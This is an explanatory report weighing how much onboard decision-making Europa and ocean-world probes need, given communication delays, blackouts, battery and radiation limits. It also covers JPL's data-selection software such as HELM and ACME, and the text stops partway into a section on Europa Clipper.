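# Autonomous science probes for Europa and other ocean worlds: how much onboard decision-making is justified

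## Europa, the missions and the basic terms

An ocean world is a moon or planet that has, or probably has, a liquid ocean, often under a shell of ice. Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus are the two where many scientists most want to look for life. A radio signal takes more than half an hour to reach either of them, and a lander on Europa would be out of contact with Earth about half the time. When scientists can't respond in time, either software on the spacecraft makes the decisions they would normally make, such as which pictures to send home or whether to use up a sample, or nobody does. Mission designers have to settle how many of these decisions to leave to the software, and the answer may differ for pictures and samples.

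### Why Europa and Enceladus

Jupiter's moons Ganymede and Callisto and Saturn's moon Titan may well have oceans too. *Ocean Worlds Exploration and the Search for Life* (Howell, Stone and colleagues, 2020), a white paper from a NASA research network, singles out Europa and Enceladus because their oceans lie directly on rock. Water reacting with rock produces chemicals that are out of balance with their surroundings, and microbes can live off that imbalance without sunlight, as some do on Earth's deep sea floor. The gravity of Jupiter and Saturn also keeps both moons geologically active, which moves material between the surface and the ocean and prevents the chemicals from reaching balance.

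The ice is also thinner, at least by outer solar system standards. Howell and colleagues estimate that both shells are between a few kilometres and a few tens of kilometres thick. AP's *NASA's Europa Clipper buzzes Earth on its way to Jupiter* gives more than 24 kilometres for Europa and almost 160 for Ganymede.

Jets near the south pole of Enceladus throw water vapour and ice into space, so a spacecraft can sample the interior without drilling. The evidence for similar plumes on Europa is weaker. A lander there would have to search for biosignatures, measurable features that may indicate past or present life, in surface ice containing material that has come up from below.

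### What is flying and what is only on paper

Two of the missions that matter here are on their way to Jupiter. The others exist as studies and prototypes.

NASA's Europa Clipper launched on 14 October 2024 (NASA, *Europa Clipper Mission Timeline*, 2025). It flew past Mars in March 2025 and, according to NASA (2026), passed Earth at an altitude of 3,228 kilometres on 3 December 2026. Cowing (2026), in *Europa Clipper Astrobiology Droid Successfully Completes Earth Gravity Assist Flyby*, reported that the spacecraft was in good shape and on track. It should enter orbit around Jupiter in April 2030 and work until 2034. It will make about 50 close passes of Europa instead of orbiting the moon, which limits its time in the worst of the radiation.

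Clipper has nine instruments and, as AP points out, no life detectors. Its job is to find out whether Europa could support life. One of its first tasks is to confirm that the ocean exists, which JPL's *NASA's Europa Clipper Zooming by Earth on Way to Jupiter’s Icy Moon* says the magnetometer is meant to do. (JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, manages the mission.) Clipper's need for onboard decision-making is fairly modest because its passes are typically weeks apart, so the ground team, the scientists and engineers on Earth who command a spacecraft and interpret its data, can study one pass before the next. Events move too fast for the team only during the pass itself.

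The European Space Agency's Jupiter Icy Moons Explorer (Juice) launched in April 2023 and is due at Jupiter in 2031. It will concentrate on Ganymede and pass Europa twice. After launch, a tiny pin jammed its radar boom, and teams on Earth spent weeks heating and jolting the spacecraft until the boom came free (Buntz, 2025, *Europa’s lost decade*). A battery-powered lander would not last long enough for a repair like this.

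That lander is the Europa Lander, a NASA concept. Engineers have worked out surface autonomy in more detail for it than for any other mission. It would dig about 10 centimetres into the ice, where JPL expects complex molecules to be somewhat protected from radiation, and analyse the material in a miniature onboard laboratory. JPL built prototype hardware and software and tested them on the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska, where the system collected samples by itself.

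Nobody is building the flight version of the Europa lander. Congress set aside $195 million in fiscal 2019 to mature the technology, but by mid-2025, according to Buntz, NASA had not funded the mission for several years. The 2023–2032 decadal survey, in which American planetary scientists set their priorities for the decade, had also ranked the mission lower than before. Gizmodo's *NASA Pulls the Plug on Europa Lander* describes it as essentially mothballed. Nothing suggests a revival in the next budget. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, describes a Senate proposal with $7.43 billion for science and singles out Mars Sample Return, but does not mention a Europa lander. An omission from a news summary is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other reports.

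The survey preferred Enceladus. It ranked the Enceladus Orbilander, a single spacecraft that would orbit the moon and then land on it, second among new flagship missions, behind a Uranus orbiter. This too is a concept, and Buntz puts its launch in the late 2030s and its landing in the early 2050s. The lander engineers hope to apply their work to Enceladus. One of them, Bowkett, says in Ars Technica's *Testing a robot that could drill into Europa and Enceladus* that many of the lessons about autonomous sampling should transfer, with less radiation to handle. That hope is reasonable, though a mission with more time on the surface would have less need to work quickly.

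Probes that would go through the ice are the furthest off. The leading design is the cryobot, a robot that melts its way down. Howell and colleagues set out a programme to make cryobots ready for flight in the 2030s, with autonomy and communication through the ice among the unsolved parts. A test machine called VALKYRIE has melted through tens of metres of Alaskan glacier, but Europa's shell may be a thousand times thicker. Kevin Hand, the Europa Lander's project scientist, would love to see a submersible in Europa's ocean but told Ars Technica that it is technologically "quite a big leap".

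### Distance, blackouts, radiation and power

Light takes 8.3 minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth, a distance of one astronomical unit. Jupiter is about five times farther from the Sun than Earth is (Clarksville Online, *NASA’s Europa Clipper Slingshots Past Mars for Critical Gravity Assist*, 2025), so the distance between the two planets ranges from roughly four units, when they are on the same side of the Sun, to six, when they are on opposite sides. A signal therefore takes about 33 to 50 minutes to travel one way, and a round trip always takes more than an hour. *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions* (Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues, 2023), the paper on JPL's lander software, uses a delay of 45 minutes, which only makes sense as a one-way figure.

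For a lander, the bigger problem is the blackout, a period when a spacecraft cannot communicate with Earth. Europa orbits Jupiter once every 85.2 hours and always keeps the same face towards the planet, so it also rotates once in that time. From a fixed spot on the ice, Earth is above the horizon for about half of each orbit and below it for the other half, a little over 42 hours. Published figures vary slightly: Wagner and colleagues round to 42 hours out of every 84, while *AI Space Cortex* (2025), a paper on an experimental control system for landers, gives about 40 hours of contact per orbit.

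A relay, meaning a second spacecraft overhead that passes messages on, could shorten the silence, but the lander's design may not include one.

Other missions might go longer without ground contact. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) mentions a Mercury lander that would work alone through a six-week night. Blackouts are a harder problem at Europa because they would take time from such a short mission. The lander would run on a battery that it could not recharge. Engineers studied a longer-lived version with a radioisotope generator, which makes electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, but it added cost and technical risk.

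Radiation also limits the lander's life. Jupiter's magnetic field traps fast charged particles, and Europa orbits where they are concentrated, so electronics on the surface degrade from the day of landing.

Wagner and colleagues plan for a lander to last 20 to 30 days. Astrobiology (2025), summarizing later JPL work, puts the limit at several months. The lifetime depends largely on how often the lander digs and how much power it draws while idle. Europa orbits Jupiter only eight or nine times in 30 days, which gives the ground team few chances to review results and change the plan.

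Downlink, the transmission of data to Earth or the amount a spacecraft can send, is also limited. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) cites a little over 187.5 megabytes for the lander's whole 30-day mission, including engineering data. That is about the size of a few dozen phone photographs.

### Why flight computers are slow

Onboard decision-making software has to run on spacecraft computers, which are far behind those on Earth, mainly because of radiation. A fast particle passing through a chip can flip a stored bit or permanently damage the circuit. Manufacturers therefore make radiation-hardened processors with sturdier circuits and built-in error correction. The market for them is small, and its customers value a long record of reliability over speed. Testing takes years, and a mission then commits to its hardware years before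 launch.

The standard example is the RAD750, a radiation-hardened version of a desktop processor from the late 1990s. The one that controls the Perseverance rover on Mars runs at 133 megahertz and executes about 266 million instructions per second. An ordinary phone has several processor cores, each running at more than ten times that clock speed.

Spacecraft may soon have much more computing power. NASA's High Performance Spaceflight Computing project is developing a hardened chip with Microchip Technology, an American manufacturer. The design goal was up to 100 times the computing power of current flight processors. JPL began testing the chip in February 2026, and SciTechDaily's *NASA’s New AI Processor Is 500x Faster Than Current Space Computers* (2026), which reprints JPL's account, puts the chip's early performance at roughly 500 times that of the hardened processors now in use. This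 is a developer's early laboratory result, and the chip still has to be certified for flight, but even a fifth of that gain would meet the original goal.

The shortage of computing power also limits what can be concluded from the lander research. Wagner and colleagues say they did not restrict their design to the computing power available in flight, because another part of the project was working on suitable hardware. Their demonstrations therefore show that the software works, but not that a RAD750 could run it.

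### From fixed commands to onboard autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out prescribed steps without a human operating it, so every deep-space probe is automated. Onboard autonomy is the further ability to choose among actions based on the spacecraft's own measurements, without waiting for a command from Earth. It is usually called science autonomy when those choices are scientific (analysing data, selecting what to send, deciding what to measure next).

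A spacecraft can have a lot of one and little of the other. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity took off, flew and landed by itself, but Wagner and colleagues note that it followed waypoints people had picked.

Four kinds of software come up often, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose a lander is scheduled to spend the morning digging a trench 10 centimetres deep and then photographing the horizon, but the ice is harder than expected.

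With a **fixed command sequence**, the ground team writes every step and its timing, such as digging from 10:00 to 12:00 and starting the camera at 12:30. If the trench is only 6 centimetres deep at noon, the arm still stops and the camera still starts on time. Mars rovers have mostly worked like this. Wagner and colleagues describe sequences of hundreds of commands that experts review one by one and the rover then runs exactly as written.

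A **conditional sequence** adds tests. For example, if the trench is shallower than 10 centimetres at noon, the spacecraft digs for another hour and skips the photograph. The spacecraft now reacts to what it measures, but people wrote both branches and can read them before sending them. The weakness is that the sequence has no branch for a situation nobody foresaw.

An **onboard planner** is software that decides what to do and when, instead of following a script. The ground team supplies the jobs, their priorities and the limits on time and energy. If the digging overruns, the planner might move the photograph to the afternoon without instructions from Earth. The planner that JPL developed for the lander concept also corrects its own estimates. If one sample uses more energy than predicted, it allots more for the next.

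A **learned model** is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. In the invented case, it might score each patch of ground in a camera image for how easily the arm could dig there. *AI model masters new terrain at NASA facility* (Larson, 2025) reports that researchers at the University of Illinois trained a model to choose where to scoop, then watched it control a robot on JPL's lander testbed. Such a model may cope with terrain that no rule-writer imagined, but reviewers have no list of rules to check.

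What the software is allowed to do matters at least as much as how it works, and these four are not listed in order of increasing authority. A two-line conditional sequence can end an experiment if it empties the last sample into an oven, while a learned model that only suggests which image to send first can do little harm. Engineers also combine the four, for instance by feeding a learned model's scores to a planner.

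### Fault protection and safe mode

Spacecraft have made some decisions on their own for decades, because some failures would destroy them before a reply could arrive from Earth. Fault protection is the software and hardware that detect failures and respond to them without help from Earth, for example by switching to a backup computer or turning off a heater that has stuck on. If it cannot fix the problem, it usually puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a protective state in which the spacecraft stops non-essential work and waits for instructions. An error caused by a stray particle can trigger safe mode even when nothing is damaged.

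A few days in safe mode would probably do little harm to Clipper during its long cruise. But a Europa lander that entered safe mode just as Earth set would run on its non-rechargeable battery for more than 42 hours before anyone could contact it to find out what had gone wrong.

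## What waiting for Earth costs

Suppose the ground team wants to approve the spot where a Europa lander will dig. The lander sends its pictures, and scientists choose a target and send back a command. At the distance planned for the surface mission, the two signals together take about 70 minutes. The discussion on Earth probably takes longer. If Earth sets before the command arrives, the lander also has to wait for it to rise again.

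### Eight and a half orbits

The simplest estimate assumes one decision per orbit. The lander sends its data when Earth rises, the team works through the rest of the contact period and the blackout, and the command arrives when Earth rises again. Each round takes 85.2 hours, or about three and a half days, so a 30-day mission has time for about 8.5 rounds.

A procedure with three rounds of approval (for example, before digging, before scooping up ice and before putting it into an instrument) takes 256 hours, more than a third of the mission. *Science Goals and Mission Architecture of the Europa Lander Mission Concept* (Hand, Phillips and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the full design, calls for at least three samples. Three approvals for each would require nine rounds, more than the mission has time for.

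This estimate is pessimistic. Earth stays above the horizon for about 40 hours at a time, and a team working in shifts might finish a round in ten hours (an illustrative figure, not one from the mission studies). Up to four rounds would then fit into one contact period if the lander could do its part that fast. The blackout would matter only when a question came up late in the contact period or after Earth had set.

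The effect of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. In *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution*, their 2024 paper on the lander's planning software, Russino, Wang and colleagues point out that a one-hour delay can push a downlink back 42 hours, to the next time Earth is in view. The same delay makes no difference if the lander was going to wait for that contact anyway.

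### Waiting after failures

The team can plan its approvals, but not the failures that also need a decision. Russino and colleagues estimate the cost of these with a short formula for a lander that stops and waits for Earth whenever a task fails:

value returned = v × (E − p × n × w)

Here E is the energy in the battery, n is the number of tasks, p is the chance that each one fails, and w is the energy used in each wait for Earth. The lander therefore waits p × n times, which uses p × n × w of the battery's energy. The rest goes into useful work, and v is the average scientific value the lander gets from each unit of that energy.

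A lander with software that fixes some failures by itself waits for Earth less often. Russino and colleagues assume that one task in ten fails. Simple measures, such as trying again, fix 30% of the failures, and rescheduling fixes 60% of the rest. In a plan of 100 tasks, the lander would then wait for Earth about three times instead of ten. Rescheduling uses some energy, but much less than waiting.

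In 50 simulations of each approach, the results broadly followed the formulas. This is weak evidence for a real lander, because the failure rates were assumed and every simulated fix worked. The formulas are more useful for showing that the case for autonomy depends on how often tasks fail and how much energy waiting uses. If either is low, fixing failures on board saves very little.

### Energy used while idle

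Hand and colleagues give the lander a battery of about 60 kilowatt-hours, enough for an average of 83 watts over 30 days. While waiting for Earth, the lander uses some of this energy to run its computer and keep its parts warm on a surface at about −180°C. It can't switch everything off, because the batteries need waste heat from the electronics and from their own discharge to stay above freezing.

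If the lander drew 30 watts while idle (an invented figure), a 43-hour blackout would use 1.3 kilowatt-hours, about 2% of the battery, and eight blackouts would use 17%. At 10 watts, all eight would use less than 6%. Low-power electronics, which the lander team was also exploring, would reduce the energy used while waiting without giving the software any new authority.

According to Hand and colleagues, the battery also holds more than enough energy for seven full days of activity, in which the lander would collect, process and analyse three samples and send the results to Earth. If everything went to plan, a 30-day mission would have about 23 days left over, enough for six one-orbit rounds. On these figures, the minimum mission doesn't need much science autonomy. Onboard decisions would mainly allow extra samples and leave more time to deal with problems, which will probably arise on a surface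 that nobody has seen up close.

### How a longer life changes the case

The lander's expected lifetime has grown since the first version, and the case for autonomy depends on which figure one uses.

NASA's *Europa Lander Science Definition Team Report* describes the 2016 design, which had a relay orbiter, a 45 kilowatt-hour battery and a baseline life of a little over 20 days. *The Europa Lander Mission*, a 2018 NASA talk on that design, allows for an exchange between Earth and the lander about every two days. The 2018 redesign removed the relay and raised the life to about 30 days. By 2022, Hand and colleagues thought 60 days was possible with low-risk changes to the power system and were studying 90. JPL work from 2025 mentions a limit of several months, which the table treats as 120 days.

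| Version | Life | Time per round | Rounds available | Share of life taken by three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, with relay | 20 days | 2 days | 10 | 30% |
| 2018, direct to Earth | 30 days | 3.55 days | 8.5 | 36% |
| 2022, modified power system | 60 days | 3.55 days | 17 | 18% |
| 2022, under study | 90 days | 3.55 days | 25 | 12% |
| 2025, upper limit | 120 days | 3.55 days | 34 | 9% |

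The 2018 design lasts ten days longer than the 2016 one but has fewer rounds, because it no longer has the relay. After that design, the argument from lost time gets steadily weaker. Nine rounds of approval don't fit into 30 days, but they would take up a little over a third of a 90-day mission. That is a lot of time, but a team that badly wanted to approve each step could accept it.

Even with a longer planned life, a lander risks much more by waiting before its first sample than before its fourth. Radiation or a fault could end the mission early, and a lander that fails before its first sample returns no sample results.

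The early schedule was also tight for reasons other than blackouts. The 2018 talk gives two days to checking the lander, two to trying out the arm and cameras, and six to surveying the site and planning the samples. Half of the 20 days would pass before the first sample. The remaining ten allow two days for each of five samples, so one missed exchange could cost a sample, unless the team found time elsewhere. (NASA's report on the same design does claim some schedule margin.)

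### How much the radio can send

The lander's minimum data return of 187.5 megabytes (1.5 gigabits) averages about 22 megabytes per orbit. Hand and colleagues expect a data rate of 48 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem.

Even at this rate, sending all 187.5 megabytes takes only 8.7 hours, while Earth is in view for roughly 340 hours over the mission. The main shortage is energy. The transmitter puts out 100 watts of radio power and draws more than that from the battery, so transmitting whenever Earth was in view would use at least 34 of the battery's 60 kilowatt-hours. The radio also heats up as it runs and has to stop above a certain temperature.

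Asking Earth for a decision also uses some of this data budget. JPL's prototype software has a category called "decisional" data, which the lander must send at the next scheduled downlink to give operators the context they need. The more decisions the team keeps for itself, the more pictures and readings it needs promptly, whether or not they have much lasting scientific value.

The Enceladus Orbilander has a slower link, at 34 kilobits per second, but far more time. It could send about 122 megabytes in an eight-hour session with an antenna on Earth (an assumed length). According to *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures*, the concept has a 176-day primary science phase, with up to seven observations from most of its life-detection instruments. The raw data total about 1 gigabyte, or 0.29 gigabytes without the nanopore sequencer, which reads long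 molecules such as DNA. Sending the full gigabyte would take eight or nine sessions.

The Orbilander therefore doesn't need software to choose among its planned observations, but its budget looks ample because its designers planned so few. The same paper argues that so few observations could miss a rare biosignature, or detect one without letting scientists rule out a non-living cause. Some life-detection instruments could produce 10,000 times more raw data than a mission can transmit, so using them fully would require selecting or summarizing data on board. The case for autonomy here is that it would allow a more ambitious search, not that the planned mission would fail without it.

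### Which decisions are urgent

A probe may need to decide on board because an event would be over before a command could arrive, or because waiting for a command, though possible, would use up mission time. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 white paper, concentrates on the first reason. It calls for autonomy when the spacecraft must react sooner than it could send data to Earth and get a command back. The paper was written by people who work on autonomy and were asking for more investment in it, but this part of the argument is hard to dispute.

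The table applies both reasons to four kinds of mission.

| Mission | Time and contact | Decisions that can't wait | Decisions that usually can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyby spacecraft (Europa Clipper) | About 50 passes, typically weeks apart | Recovering from a fault during a pass | What to observe on the next pass |
| Orbiter that later lands (Enceladus Orbilander) | Months of science work | Steering around hazards while landing | Where to land, and most choices of sample |
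| Battery-powered lander (Europa Lander) | 30 days or more, about half in blackout | Landing, managing heat and energy, recovering from faults | Interpreting results, and choosing the next site if Earth is in view |
| Under-ice probe (cryobot) | Years, with messages relayed through the ice | Controlling the descent, avoiding obstacles, handling faults | Long-term goals, and perhaps some samples |

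The main danger for Clipper is entering safe mode during a Europa flyby. According to the white paper, safe mode is acceptable during the cruise, but during a flyby it could leave the mission short of its requirements. Clipper most needs software that gets the instruments working again before the flyby ends. This means responding to a fault, which requires no judgement about what is scientifically interesting.

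A pause can also delay a mission by longer than the pause itself. NASA's Dawn spacecraft lost four days of engine thrust on its way to the dwarf planet Ceres and, according to the white paper, reached its first planned orbit there 26 days late.

Landing is the clearest case in which a probe would have no time to wait for instructions from Earth. The best existing pictures of Europa have a resolution of about 6 metres per pixel, which is too coarse to show small hazards, so the lander would have to find them on the way down. From a height of 500 metres, a laser sensor would map an area 100 metres across in 5-centimetre detail, and software would steer the lander to the nearest safe spot.

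Once the Orbilander has landed, the time pressure mostly disappears. Each instrument makes seven observations in 176 days, or about one every 25 days, so the team has plenty of time to study one result before ordering the next test. The Europa lander has no such gap. Most of its scientific choices could physically wait for Earth, and the reason to make them on board is what the lander would lose by waiting. Cwik and McKinnon (2018), in *Ocean Worlds*, include "when to sleep and wait for ground command" among the things the lander would have to manage for itself.

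The effect of waiting is harder to judge for under-ice probes. Cwik and McKinnon describe a cryobot that sends messages up through six to eight transceivers in the ice and works for several years, so losing a few days matters much less than it does for the lander. But its descent is risky throughout. It melts its way down with heat from a radioisotope source, perhaps helped by a drill and water jets, and it has to sense and avoid obstacles. Decaying plutonium keeps producing heat, so stopping to wait for advice may be difficult. Some science would also be urgent, because a probe that has melted past an interesting layer may not be able to go back.

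### Alternatives to onboard decisions

Engineers have studied several ways to shorten the Europa lander's wait for Earth or reduce the resources it uses while waiting.

The 2016 design included a relay orbiter that would have circled Europa about once a day, kept the lander in view for 10 hours out of every 24, and returned more than 4 gigabits, well over twice the later minimum. In 2017 the review board and NASA headquarters told the team to remove it to save money. An independent estimate put the version without it at $2.8 billion, excluding operations. A relay would end the 42-hour silences, but the team still expected a full exchange only every two days. Radiation would also have limited the orbiter to about 30 days, which made a longer-lived lander hard to justify, according to NASA's report.

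A longer-lived power source would do more to weaken the case for autonomy, as the lifetime table shows. Hand and colleagues considered solar panels and a radioisotope generator. Solar power is weak at Jupiter's distance, and the panels would need heavy rechargeable batteries to get through 43 hours of darkness. A generator would work in the dark, but it would add mass and make it harder to control heat and fit the instruments. It would also raise planetary-protection concerns, because the ice may connect to a habitable ocean that the probe could contaminate.

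The remaining option is a bigger battery. The lander's cells store over 700 watt-hours per kilogram, so storing 60 kilowatt-hours takes at most about 86 kilograms of cells. A bigger battery adds to the mass that must be landed, but it looks like the most practical alternative up to the point where radiation limits the mission. It wouldn't help with faults that need an immediate response.

More antenna time would be of limited help, since the lander lacks the energy to transmit for most of the hours when Earth is in view. Using more antennas at once would help more, because together they can receive a faster signal from the same transmitter, letting the lander send more data for the same energy. The lander's expected rate of 48 kilobits per second already depends on a group of antennas in the Deep Space Network, NASA's system for communicating with distant spacecraft, and demand for that network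 exceeds its capacity. Laser links might eventually carry up to 40 times as much data. Neither extra antennas nor lasers would let the lander reach Earth while Europa blocks the signal.

Conditional sequences are the cheapest alternative and perhaps the most underrated. A fixed sequence with no branches would be risky. Digging once, then collecting, moving, analysing and reporting on three samples takes at least 13 tasks, and if each has a 10% chance of failing, all 13 succeed only about a quarter of the time. But people can write many useful branches in advance. Even JPL's prototype uses a short rule for choosing samples. It takes up to three at a site while the results are positive, and moves to the next site after a negative one. A conditional sequence could follow that rule without an onboard planner.

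Russino and colleagues list 16 sources of uncertainty for the lander, including slow digging, a collapsing trench, a sudden drop in battery level and a false report that a task succeeded. If each either happened or didn't, there would be 65,536 combinations, though a sequence wouldn't need a branch for every one, because a single rule for slow digging can apply whatever the battery level. Problems are harder to plan for when they interact. For example, a slow dig might use energy meant for the radio and also continue past the time when Earth sets. People writing a sequence can foresee some of these cases, but a planner can work out a new schedule for combinations that nobody listed. The strongest argument for an onboard planner on this lander is therefore that it can manage time and energy. Much of the scientific choice could still follow rules that people wrote before landing.

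## Choosing which data to send to Earth

One of JPL's prototype microscopes for ocean worlds records 1.26 gigabytes in a 20-second video, almost seven times the Europa lander's minimum data return for its whole mission. At the lander's expected 48 kilobits per second, the video would take 58 hours to send, longer than Earth stays above the horizon. A mission carrying this microscope would need onboard software to choose what to send, because scientists can't pick out the best parts of a video they haven't received.

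The microscope belongs to the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS), a set of six instruments for finding life in liquid water. Three are microscopes, and the other three separate and identify dissolved chemicals. One observation with all six produces about 2.6 gigabytes. Wronkiewicz and colleagues describe the microscope software in *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures*, which is also the source of the 10,000-fold figure for the gap between raw data and downlink.

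Ordinary compression falls far short of closing that gap. Zip compression shrinks the 2.6 gigabytes only to 1.7. Methods that discard detail, such as JPEG, can make an image 10 to 50 times smaller before people notice much damage, but they can still distort what scientists need to measure. To reduce the data further, the software has to identify which parts matter.

### From a video to a place in the queue

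HELM, JPL's software for the holographic microscope, searches for particles that swim. Swimming is a useful biosignature because it doesn't depend on what an organism is made of.

HELM starts with 300 raw frames, each 2,048 pixels square. These are holograms, which record the full depth of the water chamber in a flat, smeared image. Turning them into sharp three-dimensional pictures takes hours on a modern computer, so HELM works on the smeared frames at half resolution. This makes it less sensitive to cells far from the central plane of the chamber. Its designers accept the reduced sensitivity because, if the water contains cells, some should drift through that plane.

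HELM then finds particles by using the median of all the frames as a background, marking pixels that differ from it and grouping neighbouring ones together. It links each particle to the nearest one in the next frame to form a track, and joins tracks across short gaps. For every track it calculates 23 numbers, such as the average speed and how far the direction differs from that of the other particles. A random forest, a learned model that combines the results of many decision trees, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the particle is swimming rather than drifting.

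HELM then builds a summary containing the tracks, small full-resolution crops around the interesting particles, and a "motion history image" in which the colour of each pixel shows when that pixel changed most. Drifting particles leave straight streaks, while swimmers leave curves or zigzags. The summary averages 667 kilobytes, nearly 1,900 times smaller than the video. FAME, a sister program for the fluorescence microscope, shrinks its data by a factor of about 2,200. The lander could fit about 280 HELM summaries into its 187.5 megabytes if it sent nothing else.

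Even so, a 1,900-fold reduction doesn't close a 10,000-fold gap, so the software also has to rank the summaries. HELM estimates the scientific value of each video from its five best tracks:

utility = (P₁d₁ + P₂d₂ + P₃d₃ + P₄d₄ + P₅d₅) / (5 × 300)

P is the probability that a particle is swimming, and d is the number of frames in which HELM tracked it. Five particles with P = 1 that stay in view throughout give a score of 1. One such particle gives 0.2, so the formula gives higher scores to water with several organisms.

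A separate program, JEWEL, adjusts the score for novelty. It describes each video with nine numbers covering the size, speed and movement of its particles, and compares them with those of the videos already sent. The final score is:

score = utility × (1 − α × similarity) × quality

Similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely a video resembles the most similar one already sent. Quality falls if, for example, the microscope was vibrating. The ground team sets α, also between 0 and 1, to control how much novelty counts. Suppose α is 1 and two videos of perfect quality are waiting to be sent. One with a utility of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.06. The other, with a utility of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.1, scores 0.18, so it is sent first.

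JEWEL puts the highest-scoring summary in the downlink, recalculates the other scores and repeats this until the downlink is full. Everything else stays on board. Operators can change a score by hand or reserve part of the downlink for a particular instrument.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, novelty can never raise a score above the utility, and a video with a utility of zero stays at the bottom however unusual it is. The team also tried ranking by novelty alone, which moved natural seawater samples with large, fast particles up the ranking. Wronkiewicz and colleagues suggest this approach mainly for later in a mission, or for when the first results are disappointing. Until then, another instrument would have to detect any organism that didn't swim.

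### Tests on swimming microbes

The team tested HELM on 41 laboratory videos in which people had labelled 778 tracks, 213 of them as swimming. The team chose recordings without instrument problems, so the results apply to fairly good conditions. Given one swimming and one drifting particle, the random forest rates the swimmer higher about 92% of the time.

HELM's ranking of whole videos was weaker. Its correlation with the ranking from human labels was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. Ignoring ties, this means HELM put about three-quarters of video pairs in the right order, compared with half for guessing.

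In one video, people labelled ten swimmers, and the best five stayed in view for all 300 frames, so the formula should give a score of 1. HELM tracked its best five for only about 200 frames and gave them probabilities of 0.4 to 0.6, which produced a score of about a third. The cells were faint, sometimes overlapped, and moved in slow curves that were rare in the training data. In crowded water, the score was 0.1 to 0.2 too high because many drifting particles got middling probabilities. In simulated videos, heavy crowding cut tracking performance by more than half.

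The team then tested OWLS for a week at Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California. Several hours of holographic video showed only two clear swimmers, in view for 12 seconds. The water was far more crowded than HELM was designed for, and the software struggled to tell tracks apart. The scientists found both swimmers themselves by looking at the motion history images, within about ten minutes of opening HELM's summaries. Nobody labelled the field recordings in full, so we don't know how many swimmers both the software and the scientists missed.

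HELM took 125 seconds to process each video on the field computer. Wronkiewicz and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly 1,000 seconds on a processor like the RAD750, still far less than the 51 hours needed to send a zipped video at the lander's data rate. Memory may be a bigger obstacle, because HELM used up to 1.9 gigabytes and such processors typically have only megabytes.

### Mass spectra

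OWLS also includes a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. An electric field first pulls the molecules through a thin tube at different speeds, so they reach the spectrometer at different times. The measurements form a grid, with time on one axis and mass on the other, and a compound appears as a peak. Each sample produces 100 megabytes of data or more, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine.

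Mauceri, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous CE Mass‐Spectra Examination for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor*, describe the software for this instrument, ACME. It finds the peaks, keeps the raw data around each one and replaces the rest with a short description of the background. It also scores each sample for scientific utility, for difference from earlier samples and for signs of particular target compounds. According to the preprint, *Autonomous CE Mass-Spectra Examination (ACME) for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS)*, this shrinks the data by two to three orders of magnitude, so 100 megabytes become between 100 kilobytes and 1 megabyte. (JPL's *Onboard Science Autonomy* gives three to four orders of magnitude for OWLS as a whole, which is higher than ACME's own figure.)

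The team used laboratory samples to test how well ACME finds peaks, the step that everything else depends on. If a peak is too faint for the software to recognize, it is kept only as part of the background description, from which scientists probably couldn't reconstruct it.

According to the preprint, ACME keeps most of the scientifically relevant information. *In-situ Science Data Analysis and Curation for the Europa Lander Mission Concept* (Marchetti, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) reports a less reassuring result from another JPL team using different software. The team simulated 62 megabytes of data from a group of lander instruments, then kept either only the interesting parts or only summary statistics, such as the position and height of each peak, and estimated how much scientific value survived.

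| Value of the original data | Interesting parts only | Summary statistics only |
|---|---|---|
| High | 43 MB, 72% of value kept | 1 MB, 6% kept |
| Medium | 9.5 MB, 38% kept | 0.08 MB, 2% kept |
| Low | 2.4 MB, 11% kept | 0.01 MB, 0.9% kept |

These percentages may understate how useful the reduced data are. They measure how much statistical information the reduced data keep about the original, but a short list of peaks can be enough to identify a compound. Reduction can also be worthwhile even when each dataset loses much of its value. In the medium case, six reduced datasets fit into the space of one original and together keep more than twice its value, but in the high case, keeping only the interesting parts gains almost nothing.

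More recently, researchers have trained models to detect signs of life in a sample, not just find peaks. Clough, Da Poian and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Biosignature Detection From Ocean Worlds Analogue CO2 Isotopologue Data*, trained a random forest on measurements of carbon dioxide from simulated ocean-world seawater, including non-living samples that mimic life. The model was right 87.3% of the time on average, whatever salts the water contained, and the researchers could trace which measurements had led to a particular wrong answer. The review *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites over 90% accuracy for another model, trained on spectra of heated samples from living, non-living and synthetic sources.

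All of these samples came from Earth, and a flight instrument will have produced few spectra for training before it arrives. *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology* (Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues, 2025) recommends training a model on plentiful data from commercial instruments, then adapting it to the smaller set from the flight instrument. Tests with Mars instruments suggest this can work. The method helps with the shortage of spectra, but not with recognizing life whose chemistry differs from everything in the training data. Da Poian and colleagues would leave the final interpretation of any biosignature to people.

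Other methods need no examples of life. Theiling, Chou and colleagues, in *Science Autonomy for Ocean Worlds Astrobiology*, suggest novelty detection, which picks out measurements that don't resemble the rest. They expect that future missions may be unable to send as much as 90% of their mass-spectrometer data. *Laser-based mass spectrometry for the detection of signatures of life* (2026) proposes grouping similar spectra on board, sending representative ones and discarding "data of little interest", such as spectra of plain rock. This would free storage for more measurements and so improve the odds of detecting life, but spectra discarded because of a grouping mistake could not be recovered.

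### Event detection for Europa Clipper

Europa Clipper has a milder version of the same problem. It can store 550 gigabits and send home about 100 after each flyby, but its instruments can collect far more than it can send. The ground team normally gives each observation a priority before the flyby, without knowing what the observation will show.

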